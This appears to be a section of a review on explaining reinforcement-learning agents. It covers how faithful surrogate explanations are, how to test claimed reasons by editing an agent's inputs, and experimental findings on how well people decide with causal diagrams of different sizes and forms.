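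A surrogate with high fidelity can still give the wrong reasons for an agent's actions. Suppose the greenhouse agent opens the valve only when the soil is dry, and the soil is dry on nearly all warm days and moist on nearly all cool ones. A surrogate that opens the valve on warm days could then match the agent 95% of the time. If a worker starts watering the soil by hand, the agent will leave the valve shut on warm days, but the surrogate will still predict that it opens.

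Language models show a similar gap. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when one language model can stand in for another that researchers can't inspect. They gave eleven models the same yes-or-no questions, then removed one sentence at a time from the prompts and measured how each model's confidence changed. For a typical pair, one model's answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but its changes in confidence accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's changes. Part of this gap arose because models often agreed on the correct answer, and the gap reversed among questions that both models got right.

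The same study gives a reason to be careful with attention weights. Different models had very similar attention patterns, but for a typical pair, these patterns explained less than 1% of the variation in how removing a sentence changed the answer. The attention weights in Yu and colleagues' method may be more informative because they apply only to parents in a learned causal graph.

Fidelity also depends on the test conditions. In *xSRL* (2024), an explanation graph correctly predicted an agent's actions 63.4% of the time in normal operation and 42.8% when an attacker interfered. Even in normal operation, a few mismatches may be important. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found simple surrogates that closely matched a neural network's outputs but left out what made the network good at its task. They predicted the real data worse than the network did, and some did worse than a simple model trained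 directly on the data.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that explanations from a learned SCM varied 82% less across similar states than randomly generated ones. This result shows consistency but not fidelity, because an explanation that was always the same and always wrong would score even better.

A faithful explanation of the agent may still be wrong about the greenhouse, just as a formula that faithfully describes a neural network may be wrong about what the network models. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that this can happen even when the model's predictions are perfect.

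A researcher can test a claimed reason without inspecting the network's internals, by running the agent itself on an edited state. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) proposes using surrogates and similar tools to suggest reasons, then checking them this way. Suppose the explanation is that the agent opened the valve because the soil was dry. The researcher can change the moisture reading to normal, leave everything else the same and see what the agent does. If it leaves the valve shut, the moisture reading affected its choice.

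If the valve still opens, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent might open it whenever the soil is dry or the air is warm. On a warm, dry day, changing either reading alone would make no difference, so the researcher would have to change both. Some edits also change several things at once or create situations that can't occur, and *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* recommends marking those results as inconclusive. Even a valid test covers only one state, so a graph of the agent's reasons would need many tests for each arrow into its action.

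## How well people decide with causal diagrams

A causal graph can match both the agent and its environment and still not help the person who reads it. Developers of causal discovery algorithms rarely check whether it does. In *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg surveyed 234 papers that presented such algorithms at five major AI conferences between 2000 and 2022. Of these papers, 58% tested only how accurately the algorithm recovered known relationships, 15% tested only efficiency, such as running time, and 8% tested both. Another 2% made qualitative comparisons with earlier work, and 17% were purely theoretical. None measured whether a person could use the graph to make a decision. Every numerical score also gave all relationships equal weight, whether or not anybody could change the cause.

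Most of the evidence about readers comes from online experiments in which people advise a fictional person, sometimes with a causal diagram beside the question.

### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 people how a new college student could best avoid gaining weight. The options were a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends, or watching less TV, and the researchers counted the healthy diet as correct. Of the people given no information, 88.8% chose it, compared with 82.7% of those who read a short text about the causes of body weight and 80.1% of those who saw the same information as a diagram. People with the diagram were more likely to choose the weekend walk (14.5%, compared with 9.1%) or avoiding friends (4.4%, compared with 0.9%).

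A question about managing diabetes gave the opposite result. Among people without diabetes, 69.9% chose the best answer without a diagram and 86.6% with one. Among people with type 2 diabetes, accuracy was lower with a diagram (50.0%) than without one (61.5%), but there were only 23 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Both main results were replicated with new participants. The diagrams also made people less confident about weight and more confident about diabetes.

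People can read these diagrams when they have no prior beliefs that interfere. They answered 81% of questions correctly when using diagrams of invented systems, such as a conveyor belt with coloured switches.

But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. In *Tell me something I don't know*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2020) used five different questions about diabetes, and this time diagrams lowered the accuracy of people without the disease from 75% to 60%. One possible reason is that three of the questions were about preventing diabetes, and most people already have opinions about diet and exercise. Another is that each diagram was used for several questions, so it always contained something irrelevant to the one being answered.

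Some participants in that experiment first had to explain, step by step, how people develop and manage diabetes. Doing this tends to make people realise that they understand less than they thought. These participants' accuracy with a diagram was 71%, about the same as without one. In a second experiment, a quiz about diabetes similarly raised accuracy with a diagram from 59% to 72%. So examining their own knowledge stopped people from doing worse with a diagram than without one, but it didn't make them do better. The explanation task had no significant effect on people who had diabetes.

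### Combining a diagram with what one already believes

In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason by asking 337 people to explain their choices. Each person answered four questions about weight, retirement savings and diabetes. For each question, the researchers randomly provided a diagram, a text or nothing. Accuracy was 50.1% with a diagram, 53.5% with text and 61.6% with neither.

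People given a diagram also considered side effects, their own preferences and how hard each option would be to carry out. Their assumptions sometimes conflicted. One participant thought a healthy diet would be the hardest thing to keep up, while another thought it would be one of the easiest. Among people who received no information, those who mentioned prior knowledge, experience or feasibility were more likely to be right. Among people given a diagram, mentioning any of these didn't predict a correct answer, but those who said they had relied only on the information provided were more likely to be right.

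Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that people have trouble reconciling a causal model with beliefs that only partly match it. People who agree with the model have nothing to reconcile, and those who reject it can ignore it. This explanation fits the results for text, where people with a partial match did worse and people with no match did better. It fits the results for diagrams less well, because a partial match didn't significantly predict mistakes. The study was exploratory, and the researchers didn't measure whether participants' beliefs were correct.

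Korshakova and Kleinberg (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams*, measured knowledge and found that people who knew more about diabetes made better decisions, while people who thought they knew more made worse ones. The first result is less certain because the 2020 study with the quiz found no relationship between quiz scores and accuracy.

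An experienced grower who reads an agent's graph would probably have the same difficulty, because the graph will match only some of her beliefs about the greenhouse. She can't avoid the conflict by trusting the graph alone, since she would use her own knowledge to check it.

### Showing only the relevant path

Diagrams seem to help much more when they show only what the decision requires. In *It's Complicated*, Kleinberg and Marsh compared a large diagram of influences on body weight with extracts of two to four nodes that contained only the path to the correct answer. In a second experiment, they kept the large diagram and coloured the relevant path orange. They later extended both comparisons to twelve topics, such as saving money and choosing a college, with full diagrams of twelve nodes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

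| Topics and participants | No diagram | Full diagram | Full diagram, path highlighted | Extract plus two nodes | Extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight, 263 people | 68 | 68 | – | – | 84 |
| Body weight, 253 people | 65 | 62 | 76 | – | – |
| Twelve topics, 300 people | 59 | 60 | – | – | 73 |
| Twelve topics, 300 people | 66 | 65 | 81 | – | – |
| Twelve topics, 400 people | 54 | 59 | – | 63 | 75 |
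| Twelve topics, 800 people choosing their own diagram | 65 | 70 | – | 77 | 80 |

People never did significantly better with the full diagram than with no diagram, although it contained everything they needed for the correct answer. They did better with the extract every time. They also did better with the highlighted diagram than with the unmarked full diagram in both experiments, but the improvement over no diagram was statistically significant only on the twelve topics.

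When the researchers added two nodes and two arrows to each extract, accuracy fell from 75% to 63%, which was not significantly better than accuracy with no diagram. The additions were true, and some contradicted one of the wrong answers, so they should have made the question easier.

When people could choose how much information to see, 42% of their choices were for the extract, 23% for the extract with two more nodes, 21% for no diagram and 14% for the full diagram. People often, but not reliably, chose what would have helped them most. They were most confident about the topics where they declined a diagram, but they were right on only 65% of those. This comparison is weaker than the others because people weren't assigned to groups at random, so those who asked for the full diagram may have differed from those who asked for the extract.

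People do worse with cluttered diagrams on unfamiliar topics too. In questions about aliens who make each other dance faster or slower, people scored 81% with extracts from the diagram and 63% with the full diagram. Highlighting didn't significantly improve scores on these questions.

### Steering the reader

Only someone who already knows the right answer can cut a diagram down to the path that leads to it. The experiments' results therefore reflect both how well a diagram explains a system and how strongly it points to one option.

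One question in *It's Complicated* had no single correct answer. People could recommend either adding vegetables to meals or skipping the commercials on TV. Without a diagram, 96% recommended the vegetables and 1% recommended skipping the commercials. With the full diagram, the figures were 85% and 12%. With a three-node extract showing a chain from food advertising to diet to body weight, they were 44% and 55%. Food advertising looked like the root of the problem in the extract, although it was one influence among many in the full diagram.

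Zheng and colleagues also found that some people prefer to intervene at the start of a chain, in a case where doing so was clearly a mistake. In their problem, one alien can plant a thought in a second, who can plant it in a third, and each transmission works 90% of the time. The best way to make the third alien think of ice cream is to put the thought in the second alien's mind, because starting with the first works only 81% of the time. With a diagram, 70% of people chose the second alien and 23% chose the first. With a text description, 79% chose the second and 17% chose the first.

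People did better with diagrams than with text on a more complex structure, in which lights of several colours affected two robots (81% correct, compared with 69%). On a simple structure with two causes of one effect, they did about equally well with either format. The best format may therefore depend on the shape of the graph. These experiments did not include equations, which a reader would need to work out, for example, whether the greenhouse heater's two opposing effects add up to a gain.

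### Size and feedback loops

Korshakova and colleagues tested the effect of diagram size in finer steps. They gave 598 people questions on eight topics, including time management, fundraising and buying a car, with diagrams of six sizes. Every diagram contained the path to the correct answer.

| Nodes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

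The researchers describe the decline as linear, with no threshold at which diagrams suddenly become useless. The figures would also fit a flat line up to five nodes and a decline after that. Either way, the loss is only six percentage points, much less than in the experiments with extracts. Every group had a diagram, so the experiment can't show whether even the smallest diagrams helped. The number of arrows also increased with the number of nodes, so it's impossible to tell which caused the decline.

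In their second experiment, with 797 people, half the diagrams contained a feedback loop, such as one in which staying focused improves time management, which makes it easier to stay focused. Surprisingly, accuracy was higher with a loop (0.74) than without one (0.69), and this was true at all four diagram sizes. Korshakova and colleagues suggest that loops encourage people to think about the system as a whole. A simpler possibility is that the loop, which always included the desired outcome, drew attention to that part of the diagram.

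These loops had only two nodes, and both arrows were positive. Kleinberg and Marsh had earlier dropped a question about a feedback loop because it was hard to interpret. Still, the result gives some reason not to assume that a DAG is easier to use than a small graph with a loop.

### A better score and a worse decision

An algorithm that finds more of the true arrows scores higher on completeness, but its diagram is larger and readers make more mistakes with it. Suppose one algorithm recovers all five arrows in the greenhouse diagram and another recovers only V → M and M → G. The first scores better on all the usual measures, but a grower who only wants to know how to raise growth with the valve would probably do better with the second algorithm's diagram.

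Algorithms should still recover as many arrows as possible, because the same grower may ask about the heater tomorrow, and the smaller graph would be useless for that. It makes more sense to keep the whole graph for calculations and draw a different extract for each decision. The methods described earlier for shrinking a graph don't quite do this, because they preserve independences or predictions regardless of what the reader has to decide. Korshakova and colleagues propose giving priority to causes that people can change, especially if changing them is cheap or works quickly.

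Kleinberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people trusted a causal model less when it left out something they expected to see. Showing only an extract of a graph may therefore reduce trust. A grower who sees no arrow from temperature may conclude that the agent has overlooked the weather, when somebody has only hidden that part of the graph.

### Harder tasks and trained readers

Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, objects that these experiments could not have shown large diagrams to be useful. Participants mostly had to find the node that matched a sensible answer among implausible ones, so further detail could only hinder them. Müller designed a task in which the details should matter, using a subject participants knew nothing about, trimming horses' hooves.

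The 47 participants rated six treatments for each of five hoof problems. Some treatments removed an immediate cause of the problem or one several steps back, while others only removed the symptoms, such as by disinfecting a crack that would soon become infected again. Depending on the problem, participants saw no causal information, a single link showing whether the treatment helped, one key mechanism, a detailed chain, or that chain highlighted in a diagram of 18 to 20 nodes.

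Detailed chains and the wider diagram made people less sceptical of treatments that acted several steps back in the causal chain, but the effects were quite small. People still preferred treatments that only removed the symptoms. By contrast, people were strongly drawn to the food advertising in the three-node chain. The hoof chains for more remote causes had seven or eight steps, and people tend to assume that an effect weakens with every step, even when it doesn't. Müller also had to abandon a related experiment because more than half of the participants ignored an instruction to look up what the trimmed parts of the hoof do.

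Another objection is that nearly all these participants were members of the public, most of them giving everyday advice. An engineer checking an agent has more training, more time and a different task. General education doesn't seem to be enough, since in the experiment where people chose their own diagrams, those with graduate degrees did worse than others when using the extracts, possibly because they distrusted such simple information.

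Evidence about specialists is more encouraging. Müller describes a 2013 study by de Kwaadsteniet and colleagues in which causal diagrams helped expert clinicians and novices decide which symptoms were most informative for diagnosing a mental disorder. Without diagrams, they focused on symptoms that were too closely related to one another. The eight experienced strategy players who used CausalXRL also did well, but that study was very small.

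The task closest to running a greenhouse is controlling a simulated system, such as a chemical plant, by changing its inputs and watching its outputs. Müller reviewed studies of this task and found that diagrams of the causal links made no difference in some and helped only under particular circumstances in others. Most of the studies used abstract variables, so participants couldn't draw on knowledge of how a real system works, as an engineer would.

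An engineer also needs to notice when an arrow is wrong. The experiments on everyday decisions gave people diagrams the researchers believed were correct, then scored those people's decisions. A diagram that suits such decisions could still be poor for finding errors. If the greenhouse agent has wrongly learned that warm air wets the soil, an extract about the valve would leave out the arrow from temperature to moisture, so its readers could not find the mistake.
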